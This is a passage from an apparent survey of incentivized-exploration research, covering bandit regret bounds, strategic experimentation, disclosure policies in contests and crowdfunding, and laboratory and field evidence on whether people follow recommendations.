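The argument uses a stricter measure than ordinary regret, called swap regret, which is the sum of the gains visitors missed under each recommendation. For the Thai restaurant, for example, the missed gain is how much better off everyone who was recommended it would have been, in total, if they had all gone to the best single alternative instead.

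If swap regret is zero, each recommendation was the best choice on average over all the times the planner made it. Suppose a visitor believes she is equally likely to be any of the site's visitors, and the planner recommends Thai. Her expected payoff from following the recommendation is the average payoff of everyone who was told "Thai". No alternative would have given those people more on average, so following is her best choice. This holds for any sequence of payoffs, and therefore whatever she believes about the restaurants.

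Real algorithms have some swap regret, and what matters to an agent is how much of it falls on the recommendation she hears. If all agents follow the advice, then

her expected gain from disobeying ≤ average swap regret per agent / chance of hearing that recommendation.

Suppose a site serves 10,000 people, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and total swap regret is 100 points. If the site sends 5,000 people to the Thai restaurant, those people could have gained at most 0.02 each by going elsewhere. If it sends only 100 people there, they could have gained up to 1 each, which is the largest gain possible, so the guarantee gives them no protection.

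The paper therefore has to assume that agents expect to hear every recommendation reasonably often. It requires each agent to think that every option has some minimum chance of being better than all the others by some minimum margin, so that a good algorithm would recommend each option often enough. Earlier work uses similar conditions.

Agents must also believe that payoffs change only slowly. In that case swap regret is almost the same as ordinary regret, and the planner can use standard bandit algorithms. Agents with this belief will be willing to follow the planner's advice however the payoffs actually change, so those who are mistaken may follow advice that is bad for them.

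### How unsure an agent has to be

A visitor who knows that she is number 113,495 can't rely on the algorithm's average performance over all visitors, because it may explore on her turn even if it gives everyone else good advice. If she knows only that she is somewhere in a certain stretch of the queue, she needs the algorithm to do well on average over that stretch.

Some bandit algorithms can guarantee this for every stretch at once. The paper uses Exp4.S, by Luo and co-authors (2018). With T agents in total, its regret over any stretch of the queue grows no faster than about √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. If an agent's uncertainty covers L places in the queue, the average regret over those places is at most about √T/L. This bound is small only if L is much larger than √T.

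*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* illustrates this with customers who know their position to within about 500 places in either direction. The example is optimistic for a long queue. With a million agents, two options and the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound on regret over any stretch is about 5,400 points. Over 1,000 places, that is more than 5 points per agent, although no payoff can exceed 1. The bound falls to 0.1 points per agent only if the uncertainty covers about 54,000 places.

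The planner can instead tune the algorithm to a shorter stretch. For 1,000 places, the same calculation gives an average regret of about 0.12 per agent, but there is then no guarantee that average regret will keep falling as more agents arrive. A planner that wants to persuade people who know their position fairly well may therefore have to accept a permanent loss.

An agent who could be anywhere in a queue of a million visitors knows neither which stretch of it she is in nor her place within that stretch. If following the recommendation is worthwhile in every stretch, it is worthwhile for her. She therefore only has to believe that payoffs barely change within any one stretch, even if they change a great deal over the whole queue.

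All this makes obedience only approximately optimal, and only if others obey too. An agent may still gain a little by ignoring the advice. With a million agents who don't know their place, two options, and a belief that each option has at least a 10 percent chance of being better by 0.2, this gain could be as high as 0.09 under the paper's formula (again with the constant set to 1). With 100 million agents, the upper bound falls to about 0.01.

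Most people would not bother to work out such small gains, and Chakarov and colleagues show that this indifference can help or hurt the planner. When people change their default choice only for something clearly better, exploration becomes easier if the default is to follow advice, but it can become impossible if the default is to stick to a habit.

Suppose people ignore differences of less than 0.1. Option 1 is equally likely to yield 0 or 1. Option 2 is equally likely to yield 0.45 or 0.525, an average of 0.4875. The first agent may take option 2, because it looks only slightly worse, and so may everyone after her. Nothing the planner learns about option 2 can make option 1 look better by more than 0.05, so the planner can't send any message that would get them to switch, even though half of the time option 1 would have yielded 1 for each of them.

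### Showing people data instead of giving them advice

All these policies work only if agents know the planner's rule, trust it and reason correctly about it. Slivkins notes that this rules out risk aversion, approximate reasoning and probability matching, which means choosing each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best.

In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica and co-authors, 2020), the planner shows each agent the choices and results of some earlier agents instead of giving a recommendation, and the agent decides for herself. The selection is unbiased, meaning the planner does not choose which results to show based on how they turned out. According to Slivkins, this allows much weaker assumptions about people. The theory only has to specify how they respond to a fixed set of data, and it leaves some room for their responses to differ.

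When payoffs are noisy, people who see honest data can still end up exploring. Suppose option 1 actually succeeds 80 percent of the time, but people initially consider every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. They expect option 2 to succeed 40 percent of the time. If option 1 fails on the first try, they lower their estimate of its success rate to 33 percent and try option 2.

If everyone sees the full record, agents try option 2 only if option 1 does badly early on, which happens about 21 percent of the time. In the other 79 percent of cases, option 1 builds up such a good record that nobody ever tries option 2.

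Now suppose the planner divides the first 100 people into 50 pairs. The first person in each pair sees no results and takes option 1. The second sees only the first person's result, and tries option 2 if it was a failure. In about ten pairs the second person will try option 2, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 70,000. Chance results in small samples normally mislead people, but here the planner uses them to make it almost certain that somebody tries each option.

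These pairs form the first layer of the design. People in a later layer see the results of all the pairs, with about 90 trials of option 1 and ten of option 2, and choose the option that looks better. With only these two layers, the planner decides in advance how much to explore, so regret must grow at least about as fast as T^(2/3), as with other schedules that ignore the results.

Adding more layers can make exploration depend on earlier results. The planner can put several groups after the first layer, each of which sees a different part of that layer's results. If one option is clearly worse, every group will see this in its data and nobody will choose it. If the two options are close, chance differences in the data will lead some groups to one and some to the other, so the planner gets more data when it needs them. Slivkins reports that Immorlica and co-authors achieve near-optimal regret,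 growing at a rate close to √T.

The planner is still withholding information, since most people in the early layers would choose better if they saw everything. People also still need some trust in the planner. A visitor can read the reviews she is shown without understanding the planner's strategy, but she can't check that the site ignored the ratings when it picked them. The method also depends on keeping the groups apart. If people can see each other's results, as in the papers by Bahar and co-authors, the separate records merge into one and the group may get stuck again.

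### Agents who can turn to a rival planner

In the models discussed so far, an agent who distrusts the planner can only fall back on her own beliefs, but on the internet she can usually try another site. Two papers study how competition for users discourages exploration. Chakarov and colleagues cite one by Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2018) on two competing planners, and *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* studied rival firms in simulations.

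The running example shows how this can happen. One site publishes all its results, the other uses the threshold policy, and each learns only from its own visitors. The table gives the average payoff from visiting each site, depending on how many people the site has already served.

| Visitor to the site | Site that publishes everything | Site that uses the threshold policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
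| Second | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| Fourth and later | 0.628 | 0.7 |

Suppose each site has had one visitor, and everyone who arrives knows the rules of both sites and how many people have used each. The next visitor chooses the site that publishes everything, because it offers her 0.58 instead of 0.5, and every later visitor does the same. The exploring site never gets a second visitor, although it would be better for everyone from the fourth visitor on.

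To match its rival's offer of 0.58, the exploring site would have to stop exploring altogether and give its second visitor the best possible advice based on the results so far. A planner without competitors can persuade people to explore because they would otherwise have to do without its information. It loses this advantage when a rival gives similar information away.

However, a very small head start would change the outcome. If two more people had used the exploring site out of habit, or before its rival opened, it would have tested both options and could offer 0.7. New visitors would then prefer it. Customers who don't compare sites carefully, or a period without competition, can therefore make exploration possible.

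Users in the simulations judge firms by their recent performance, but the visitors in this example know both rules and calculate correctly. So competition can discourage exploration even if nobody misjudges the sites' quality.

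## What theory shows when agents are few, long-lived and rivals

In the models so far, each of a recommendation site's thousands of visitors chooses once. Five manufacturers considering the same new process, by contrast, each choose repeatedly and remember their own results, so a planner can withhold from each firm only what the others have found. If all are equally active, the planner can withhold 80 percent of the results from each firm when there are five, but only half when there are two. Each firm can also delay its own trials until the others have done theirs, and competing firms may gain from one another's ignorance.

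### Why shared results reduce effort

Economists call this situation strategic experimentation. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies agents who can switch at any time between a familiar option and a new one. As with good news in Che and Hörner's model, successes come at random times and only if the new option is good, so one success shows everyone who sees it that the option is good.

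Suppose the old process is worth 0.5 a year to a firm. The new one is equally likely to be good or bad. It is worth 1 a year on average if good and nothing if bad. A good process produces a success every 2.5 years on average, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A firm that knows the new process is good therefore gains an extra 0.5 a year forever, which has a present value of 5.

When a firm's belief that the process is good has fallen to p, another year of trials costs it 0.5 − p and brings an expected benefit of 0.4 × p × 5. A lone firm should stop when the two are equal, at a belief of one-sixth, which it reaches after four years without success. Two firms that cooperate count the benefit twice and continue until their belief is 10 percent, and ten cooperating firms continue until it is 2.4 percent. The table shows the total time all firms spend on the new process if no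 success comes.

| Number of firms | Total trial time if all results are public | Total trial time that is best for the group | Chance of missing a good process if all results are public | Chance of missing it under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0 years | 5.5 years | 20% | 11% |
| 10 | 4.0 years | 9.3 years | 20% | 2% |

With public results, Keller and colleagues find too little experimentation in every equilibrium where agents' choices depend only on their shared belief. (In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing her own behaviour alone.) According to Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, if all agents behave alike, they run no more trials in total than one agent would alone, and take longer to do so. At a belief just above one-sixth, a lone firm would still try the process to learn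 more. If another firm is already trying it, the first firm can learn the same thing by watching, so it goes back to the old process. When every firm reasons like this, trials become much less frequent. Below one-sixth, no firm continues, because further failures would only discourage the others. In an earlier model by Bolton and Harris (1999), where results are a noisy stream that can raise or lower beliefs, agents have an extra reason to continue because good results may persuade others to join in. This encouragement effect increases experimentation, but agents still do too little.

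The problem is just as severe when agents act in separate periods. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012) finds that two players with public results make at most one more trial than a single agent would. Keller and colleagues show that agents do better if they take turns, so that at any moment one of them knows that nobody else is about to experiment.

In Che and Hörner's model, background learning gets exploration started, but *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) finds that long-lived players free-ride on background learning as well as on one another.

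### Withholding results for a time

If a planner collected all the results and published none, each firm in the example would again learn only from its own trials and would keep trying for up to four years. Two firms could then run up to eight years of trials in total, and ten firms up to 40, far more than is best for the group. A firm that gave up would also never hear of another firm's success. The planner would rather withhold results long enough to keep firms working and then release them.

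Announcing a release date is the obvious way to do this, but it can make firms stop early. Suppose there are two firms and the date is set at 2.75 years, when they should together have done the best total of 5.5 years. Just before that date, a firm that has had no success thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the process is good, so continuing loses it 0.25 a year. If no release were coming, the chance of a success would be worth 0.5 a year and the firm would continue. But if the process is good, there is a two-thirds chance that the other firm has already had a success, which the release will reveal anyway. The chance of a success of its own is therefore worth only 0.17 a year, less than the firm loses by continuing, so it stops early.

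Cabrera's London School of Economics thesis, *Essays in learning and information*, studies a planner that instead releases all results once total experimentation reaches a threshold. A firm that stops experimenting therefore delays its own access to the others' results. If one of two firms stops for a month, the release comes half a month later. Cabrera compares this to Apple's App Store, which hides an app's reviews until the app has received a required number.

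The threshold works best with few agents. With ten firms, one firm idling for a month delays the release by only three days, which is too little to deter it. Cabrera finds that if agents start out optimistic enough and are patient enough, the planner can do better than full transparency by withholding information for a long time. But if they initially expect the new option to be worse than the old one, and there are enough of them, the planner can do no better than publish everything. Kremer and colleagues find the opposite, that a long queue lets the planner get close to the first-best, because people who choose only once can't free-ride on later results.

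These findings apply only to policies that depend solely on the planner's current belief, and only when agents might discover good news about the option. If they might instead discover proof that the option is bad, such a policy does no better than transparency.

A fixed release date can still work for people who make one irreversible choice. Knoepfle and Salmi would delay good news this way, because anyone who holds off to hear it then has to wait longer. Adopters in their model can't work for a while and then ease off until the release, as the two firms can. Bimpikis, Drakopoulos and Ehsani (2018), in *Disclosing Information in Strategic Experimentation*, also consider how to disclose results to experimenters. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, cite a 2014 version of that paper among those showing how partial disclosure and communication can improve what a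 group learns.

### Other ways to stop agents from waiting

With a few known agents, the planner can act more directly, by sharing all results with those who keep trying and cutting off anyone who stops. Cabrera notes that such punishments always make the first-best outcome achievable. In the example, a firm's average gain over keeping the old process is 1.34 if it works alone, 1.69 in a cooperating pair and 2.22 in a group of ten, so a firm loses more by being excluded from a larger group.

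However, the planner has to see who is really trying and be willing to withhold information that would help someone. Cabrera doubts that internet platforms could do this to their users. It seems more practical for a small group that has agreed to the rule in advance.

Making withdrawal final has a similar effect. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that the first-best outcome is an equilibrium if an agent who returns to the safe option can never try the risky one again. Agents then can't switch to the safe option and come back after another agent succeeds.

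The planner might withhold the agents' choices instead of their results. Suppose partners share the benefit of a success but each bears the burden of her own effort. If one partner visibly slacks, the others know that the lack of success is weaker evidence against the project, so they stay optimistic and work harder. This rewards the slacker, and Hörner and Skrzypacz report that partners therefore work more when effort is hidden. If the news that might arrive is bad instead of good, a partner who visibly slacks makes the others less confident that the project is safe and they work less, so visible effort is better.

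They also mention a proposed "black-out" phase in such collaborations, in which partners share nothing for a while. The black-out policy is the best within a certain class, but as of 2016 the best policy overall was unknown.

### When agents see choices but not results

Rivals can often see what a firm is doing but not how well it is going, and this can lead to more experimentation than sharing results does. In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, players whose results are private and who can exchange simple, unverified messages can reach the best symmetric outcome for the group, which they can't reach when results are public.

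A later paper with the same title, *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), finds that agents who see only one another's choices never experiment too little and may experiment too much. If one firm keeps using the new process, its rival may infer that the firm has had a success and try the process too. A firm without a success therefore has a reason to continue, since it may learn from its rival's trials. Nine years earlier, Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote that they knew of no model in which strategic interaction led to too much experimentation.

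Klein and Wagner (2018), in *Strategic investment and learning with private information*, report a similar trade-off for two investors who receive private signals. Keeping the signals private makes the investors less inclined to wait but creates a risk that they will over-invest.

A planner could also tell one agent more than another. In *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2018), one of two players starts with better information, and both see all later choices and results. When the public results are discouraging, the informed player's continued effort is good news to the other player, who then keeps trying as well. This encourages the informed player, and their total effort can rise over time. The advantage depends on one player knowing more than the other, so it would disappear if the planner told both players everything.

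### Hiding successes in a contest

In a contest, unlike in the settings discussed so far, one firm's success may deprive the others of a prize. Halac and colleagues ask how an organizer with a fixed prize can maximize the chance of obtaining an innovation that may be impossible. The organizer needs only one success, observes every success, and can choose what to disclose and how to divide the prize.

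If a contest gives the whole prize to the first to succeed and announces the success at once, contestants who hear no announcement learn that everyone else has failed too, and they become pessimistic. Hiding successes prevents this, because contestants can no longer infer from silence that their rivals have failed.

Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 over two periods, and each attempt costs 9. The innovation is feasible with probability 0.5, and if it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. In 1,000 such contests, a given contestant fails in the first period in 700 on average, and the innovation is feasible in 200 of those.

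In an open winner-takes-all contest, she also knows whether her rival failed. Both fail in 580 of the 1,000 contests. The innovation is feasible in only 80 of those, so a second attempt would succeed in 48. Even if her rival quit and she would get the full prize for succeeding, her expected winnings would be only 4,800/580, or 8.3, less than the attempt's cost of 9. Both contestants therefore quit, and the organizer gets the innovation in 420 contests.

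If the organizer instead says nothing until the end and divides the prize equally among everyone who has succeeded by then, a contestant who has failed once can't tell which of the 700 contests she is in. A second attempt would succeed in 120 of them. In 72 of these, her rival has already succeeded and she gets 50. In the other 48 she gets 70 on average, because her rival may succeed in the second period too. Her expected reward is 6,960/700, or 9.9. Both contestants therefore try again, and the organizer gets the innovation in 487 contests.

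Hiding successes works only if the prize is shared. If the first to succeed took everything, the 72 cases in which the contestant's rival had already succeeded would be worth nothing to her, and her expected reward would fall to 4.8. Sharing the prize without hiding successes would not help either, because contestants would know when everyone had failed. Secrecy keeps a contestant from telling whether a rival has already shown that the innovation is feasible. That possibility can persuade her to keep trying only if she would still earn something when a rival has succeeded.

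Halac and colleagues generalize this to any number of contestants who work continuously until a deadline. The table applies their formulas to an innovation that is feasible with probability 0.8. It gives the chance that somebody achieves the innovation if it is feasible.

| Cost of effort, as a share of the full prize it would win on average if the innovation is feasible | Open, winner takes all, any number of contestants | Hidden, equal shares, 2 contestants | Hidden, equal shares, 10 contestants |
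|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| 60% | 63% | 57% | 48% |

Secrecy therefore helps when the prize is large compared with the cost of effort. When the prize is small, the prospect of sharing it discourages contestants more than secrecy encourages them, and in this example the loss is greater with ten contestants than with two. In other cases, more contestants make success more likely. With even odds that the innovation is feasible and a cost of 10 percent, the chance of achieving a feasible innovation in a hidden contest rises from 96 percent with two contestants to 99 percent with ten, compared with 89 percent in an open contest.

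In a broader class of contests, the best design divides the prize equally and announces when a certain number of contestants have succeeded. The main results also hold if contestants can tell each other about their successes. In the example, a winner has no reason to tell her rival, because the news would only encourage the rival to keep working for a share.

If contestants already knew that the innovation was feasible, or if one contestant's failure gave no information about another's chances, the open winner-takes-all contest would be best. Without an organizer, a race may produce too much or too little experimentation. In the two-stage research race in *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019), firms may experiment too much when the product's value is fairly low, but free-riding can make them stop too early when it is high.

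### Agents who can pay for their own investigation

Agents may also learn about an option without choosing it. *The Wisdom of the Crowd When Acquiring Information Is Costly*, by Glazer, Kremer and Perry (2021), considers investors who arrive one after another, as on a crowdfunding site, and would rather rely on earlier investors' research than pay for their own. The platform's best policy in this model is to vary how much it reveals over time, and it may conceal some information in some periods.

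Suppose a project is equally likely to earn an investor 1 or lose her 1, and she can pay 0.1 for a report that is right 80 percent of the time. The first investor expects to gain 0.3 from using the report, or 0.2 after paying for it, so she buys one. If the platform publishes its result, the second investor has no reason to buy another. After a favourable report, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the project is good, and an unfavourable second report would only lower that to 50 percent, where she is indifferent about investing. She and every later investor therefore copy the first, so they all rely on a single report that has a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

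If the platform conceals the findings from the second and third investors, each is in the same position as the first and buys a report. The platform can then publish what most of the three reports found, which is right 90 percent of the time. The second and third investors each lose 0.1 compared with open publication, while each later investor gains almost 0.1. Concealment is worthwhile if at least three more investors follow.

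Free information can encourage paid research instead of crowding it out. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) show in *Free Information Acquisition* that the effect depends on when the information arrives and what people believe beforehand. In the example, an investor who thought the project had a 20 percent chance of being good would never buy a report, because a favourable one would raise her estimate only to 50 percent. If the platform gave her a favourable report for free, her estimate would rise to 50 percent and she would buy a second one. A planner that wants sceptics to investigate may therefore have to give them some free information first.

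### Agents who act at the same time

In *Bayesian Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins, Syrgkanis and Wu, 2016), several agents arrive in each round and affect one another's payoffs. The planner recommends an action to each agent, who sees only her own recommendation. The recommendations are incentive-compatible if each agent does best by following hers when she expects the others to follow theirs. Economists call this a Bayesian correlated equilibrium.

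Interaction can make exploration easier. Suppose a main road is worth 6 to a driver who has it to herself and 4 if she shares it, while an untested side road is worth 4.5 on average. A lone driver would never try the side road. If two drivers leave at the same time, the planner can send one to each road, and both will comply.

When people gain from making the same choice, the planner may not need private information. Suppose two colleagues each get 5 from using their old software together, 4 on average from using a new program together, and nothing from using different ones. If the planner recommends the new program to both, each will follow the advice as long as she expects the other to. But they would both do better by ignoring it together, and people who talk to each other could easily agree to that. This makes the equilibrium condition less convincing for a small group than for drivers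 who don't know each other.

### What still works with two to ten agents

Hidden contests and cutting off agents who stop trying both work with just two agents. Cabrera's threshold also suits small groups best. The investors' example needs six people.

The policies for agents who choose once need larger groups. In the earlier examples, Kremer and colleagues' policy needed nine agents to beat full transparency, and the simple scheme for noisy outcomes needed 40 to collect ten trials of each option. The guarantees for agents with unknown beliefs require people to be unsure of their place in the order, but members of a small group usually know who has gone before them.

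The planner can't simply treat a returning firm as a new agent. A firm that has tried option 1 knows the result, so the planner can no longer pool that result with worse ones to persuade the firm to try option 2. But a firm that will choose many more times has its own reason to explore, since it can use what it learns. With few agents, the planner mainly has to stop them from waiting for one another to explore.

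## What controlled experiments show about following recommendations

There seems to be no published laboratory experiment that tests incentivized exploration in full, and Slivkins cites none in his review of the field. Such a test would need subjects who choose one after another and a planner that alone sees the results. The subjects would also have to know that the planner sometimes sends people to an untested option to benefit those who come later. Experimenters have tested only parts of this mechanism, and the closest test is about allocating scarce places rather than exploring.

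### When subjects know the planner's rule

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024), in *For the 'Greater Good'*, recruited 2,600 Americans online and put them in groups of four, with two options per group and two places in each option. Option A was worth 300 points to everyone. Option B's value varied from person to person and was 100, 300 or 500 points, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. Some subjects learned what B was worth to them, and others knew only these odds. A third set knew the odds and also got a recommendation from a computer, which had everyone's values and recommended the allocation with the highest total for the group. Subjects knew this rule. Each subject named the option they wanted, and the computer then filled the places in random order.

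The recommendation is incentive-compatible. Before the recommendation, both options are worth 300 on average, but the computer sends the two people who gain most from B to B. Someone who hears "B" has a 39 percent chance that it is worth 500 to her and a 1 percent chance that it is worth 100, for an average of 374. Someone who hears "A" would get an average of 226 from B. The theory predicts that everyone will follow the recommendation, but only 74 percent did.

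In a second task, every possible value of B was 100 points lower. A subject who received a recommendation to choose B could then expect only 274 points from it, so a self-interested subject should have taken A, but 38 percent followed the recommendation. The table compares the average gain from following each recommendation, calculated from the odds, with the share of subjects who followed it.

| Recommendation | Average gain from following it | Share who followed it |
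|---|---|---|
| B, second task | −26 points | 38% |
| B, first task | 74 points | 69% |
| A, first task | 74 points | 80% |
| A, second task | 174 points | 95% |

In theory, compliance jumps from 0 to 100 percent as soon as the gain from following is positive, but in the experiment it rose gradually. This matters because the threshold policy recommends exploration up to the point where people gain nothing by following. Interpolating linearly between the two figures for B gives compliance of about 46 percent at that point. Two points are a weak basis for an estimate, but the usual assumption that indifferent agents follow recommendations looks optimistic.

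In the first task, the recommendations raised the average group total from 1,195 points to 1,262, but full compliance would have raised it to 1,348. Subjects who knew their own values did about as well, with 1,278. Refusals lowered the total because every member's choice affected how the places were shared out. Refusals do less harm in exploration, since the planner can repeat a recommendation until somebody follows it, which takes about two attempts at 46 percent compliance.

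The greater loss comes afterwards, if people also ignore what the planner has learned. In the running example, later agents average 0.7 if they follow the planner, 0.5 if they always take option 1 and 0.628 under full transparency. At least 64 percent must follow for selective disclosure to do better than full transparency, and if 74 percent follow, the average is only 0.648. Compliance might be higher at that stage, because an agent who hears "option 2" can expect to double her payoff. People also make mistakes under transparency. Of the subjects who knew exactly what both options were worth to them, 17 percent went against their own interest in at least one of the two tasks.

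When asked for their reasons, most subjects talked about risk, and over a third of these said they had chosen the safe option. But in the first task, a recommendation of B removed nearly all the risk of getting less than 300. These subjects seem to have kept thinking about the original odds, as if the recommendation had told them nothing. Two research assistants who read the explanations judged that half of the subjects had ignored the recommendation altogether.

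The experiment therefore casts more doubt on the assumption that people update their beliefs correctly than on the assumption of self-interest. Fewer than 1 percent gave altruistic reasons for their choices. In the second task, 85 percent of those who had passed a comprehension quiz chose what was best for them, compared with 77 percent of those who had made mistakes. About two-thirds had made at least one mistake, and nearly half of all subjects failed an attention check at the end. Subjects were paid about £2.36 for a 14-minute session and got no feedback between the tasks. A firm with staff to study the planner's rule would presumably do better, and regular users of a site could learn from experience how good its advice is.

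People may also dislike advice because it is private. Dasgupta and colleagues describe an experiment by Ziegler (2023) in which private signals should have led to better results than a public one, but subjects followed them less often. Ziegler attributes this partly to "aversion to complexity and differential treatment". Slivkins similarly worries that people will resent being singled out to explore. In Che and Hörner's example, private recommendations do only slightly better than public ones, so even a mild dislike of private advice could make public recommendations work better.

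Au and Li (2018) tested Bayesian persuasion with listeners who return good or bad treatment in kind. They found that the sender has to reveal more to persuade people when the good outcome is already likely. In the standard model, the sender can reveal less in that case. For example, a prosecutor can group more innocent defendants with the guilty when more defendants are guilty. If listeners resent a sender who keeps all the gains from persuasion, a planner would do better to leave its explorers some benefit than to leave them indifferent.

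Other researchers, including Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), have studied human senders as well as receivers. On a recommendation site, the sender is usually software, so receivers' mistakes matter more than senders'. Good advice does not always reduce these mistakes. In a matching experiment by Guillen and Hing (2014), subjects used the correct strategy more often when they got no advice than when they got any advice, even correct advice.

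### Advice to try something uncertain

In all these experiments, the adviser already has the relevant information. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested advice from an algorithm that is still learning. Their 587 participants chose 70 times among ten boxes. Each box had its own average payoff, typically between 40 and 60 points, and individual payoffs varied around it. Participants did three such tasks alone. Most then did three more with advice from an algorithm, which recommended the box with the highest score:

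score = estimated average payoff + φ × uncertainty about that average.

A higher φ makes the algorithm more likely to recommend boxes that the participant has rarely tried. The experiment compared values of 0.4, 1.4 and 3.3. In simulations without a human, the algorithm earned about 61 points per choice at both the lowest and highest values, so the exploratory version was no worse at the task than the exploitative one.

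| Advice in the last three tasks | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Switches between boxes per task | Average points per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 | 58.9 |
| Exploitative (φ = 0.4) | 57 | 15 | 60.4 |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 54 | 17 | 60.8 |
| Exploratory (φ = 3.3) | 35 | 26 | 60.0 |

Participants chose the recommended box half the time when the algorithm was exploratory, compared with 82 percent when it was exploitative. Part of this gap may have little to do with trust. Someone who always picks the box that looks best will usually match an exploitative algorithm even if they ignore its advice. An exploratory algorithm may also keep recommending a box that a participant has refused, because the box is still uncertain, so one refusal produces several mismatches. The published version, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025), reports that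 participants were reluctant to follow exploratory advice whether or not they had ignored the same recommendation before.

Both versions suggest that people take consistent advice as a sign of competence and frequent changes as a sign of uncertainty, even when the changes are justified. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm whose tendency to explore resembled their own. The exploitative algorithm reduced switching by a third compared with no advice, while the exploratory one did not significantly increase it. A site that always recommends what looks best may therefore make its users explore less than they would on their own.

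This test was easier in one respect than the one a planner would face, because participants kept the benefits of their own exploration. Following the advice was in their interest, and many still refused. But the algorithm had no information that participants lacked, whereas a planner's private information gives people an extra reason to follow its advice. A one-time visitor to a site also wouldn't see its advice change, so hidden exploration may work better on occasional visitors than on regular users, who can notice the changes.

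### Waiting for others and paying to look

A planner is needed only if people leave exploration to one another. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, gave pairs of players two rounds in which to try an uncertain option, with all results public. Each player could therefore let the other take the risk of trying it first. When only one player tried the option in the first round, it was the one the theory predicted in at least 96 percent of cases.

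This is good evidence that people free-ride strategically, but the players also valued information less than they should have. Someone who undervalues information has less reason to run a trial or to wait for another player's result. The theory may therefore correctly predict who explores but not how much they explore. A two-round experiment also can't show whether effort gradually dies away in a larger group, as it does in the models of firms that share their results.

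Withholding results seems to make people explore more. In *Entry and exit decisions under public and private information* (2022), subjects chose between a constant payoff and a risky one that changed gradually over time. More of them chose the risky payoff when only those who chose it could see its value. Subjects who cared only about their immediate payoff would have had no reason to choose it for the information. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people will give up some immediate payoff to learn what they can't otherwise observe. But it hid the risky payoff entirely from those who stayed out, so it does not test a planner that reveals only part of its information.

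Promising people free information can also increase exploration. In a laboratory test of their theory, Aycinena and colleagues found that subjects who initially thought one possibility more likely than the other bought more information when they expected to receive some for free later. A planner that withholds everything might therefore get less research from people with strong opinions than one that promises to tell them something.

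### When the advice serves someone else

People sometimes follow recommendations that are against their interest, as 38 percent did in the second task of Dasgupta and colleagues. *Strategic Algorithmic Advice* (2025) examines the effect of repeating such advice. In the first of its two experiments, 107 participants competed on price while an algorithm recommended prices above the level that theory predicts for self-interested rivals. Prices rose at first, especially when participants received individual recommendations, but then gradually fell towards the predicted level.

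The initial effect shows that advice can influence people even when they would gain by ignoring it. But the effect wore off as they gained experience, so a planner with long-lived agents could not rely on it. Incentive compatibility therefore matters more in a long sequence than one-shot experiments suggest. However, the participants played the role of firms, and a real firm with more at stake might not be misled even at first.

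*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) studies whether consumers benefit from being able to choose among several algorithms. Schleef first measured each subject's preferences to judge how good a recommendation was for that person. Subjects chose options with higher expected value when the algorithm considered only their own benefit. A planner that explores to help future users gives current users less of that benefit, and a rival that doesn't explore could offer them more.

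### Recommendations on a real film site

A recommendation can influence people by changing their opinion of an option or simply by bringing it to their attention. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects in a field experiment that followed more than 1,000 MovieLens users for six months. For each user, the experiment randomly divided the 750 films the site was most likely to recommend into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It never recommended films from the second, but users were asked in surveys what they expected of them, which brought the films to their attention. The third group was left alone for comparison.

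Users watched 1.2 percent of the films in the comparison group. Drawing attention to a film raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points, to 3 percent. Most of the effect of a recommendation therefore came from something other than attention. In the surveys, recommendations also changed beliefs. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. The surveys may understate this change, because users who were persuaded to watch a film straight away never reached the second survey about it.

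These results support the assumption that people treat a recommendation as information and update their beliefs in the right direction, but they don't show whether people update by the right amount. Recommendations also led users to check for themselves, raising the chance that they visited a film's details page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent, while attention alone had no effect. An agent who investigates before choosing is harder to steer towards an unproven option, because she may find out what the planner has withheld.

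Watching a film also changed what users thought of similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. So a planner that wants people to learn about a group of related options has to get someone to try one of them.

MovieLens users left most films unwatched even when the site recommended them. The site gained about one extra viewing for every 56 films it recommended, which is enough for a large platform but too little for a planner with five or ten agents. MovieLens is also non-commercial and was recommending films it predicted users would like, so they had little reason to suspect an unwarranted recommendation. Their response therefore shows how people react to advice they trust. It does not show how much exploration they would accept if they knew that some of the advice was meant to produce information for others.

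## What recommendation platforms and clinical trials do in practice

Kremer and colleagues report the Waze co-founder's admission that the app sometimes tests roads on its drivers, but they give no figure for how often this happens. They say Waze must be careful how often it "sacrifices" drivers, or people will stop using it. In an interview with the Toulouse School of Economics, Hörner said that a driver may guess that the suggested road is a test and ignore it, and that users who realize they are sometimes "guinea pigs" start to question whether each recommendation is real. Video and shopping platforms have published much more about their exploration, including experiments on real users.

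### What platforms have measured

An ordinary experiment gives some users a new system and leaves the others with the old one. This is a poor way to measure the benefit of exploration, because both groups draw on the same catalogue. If the first group's reactions show that a video is good, the second group starts getting it recommended too, so comparing the groups misses the main benefit.

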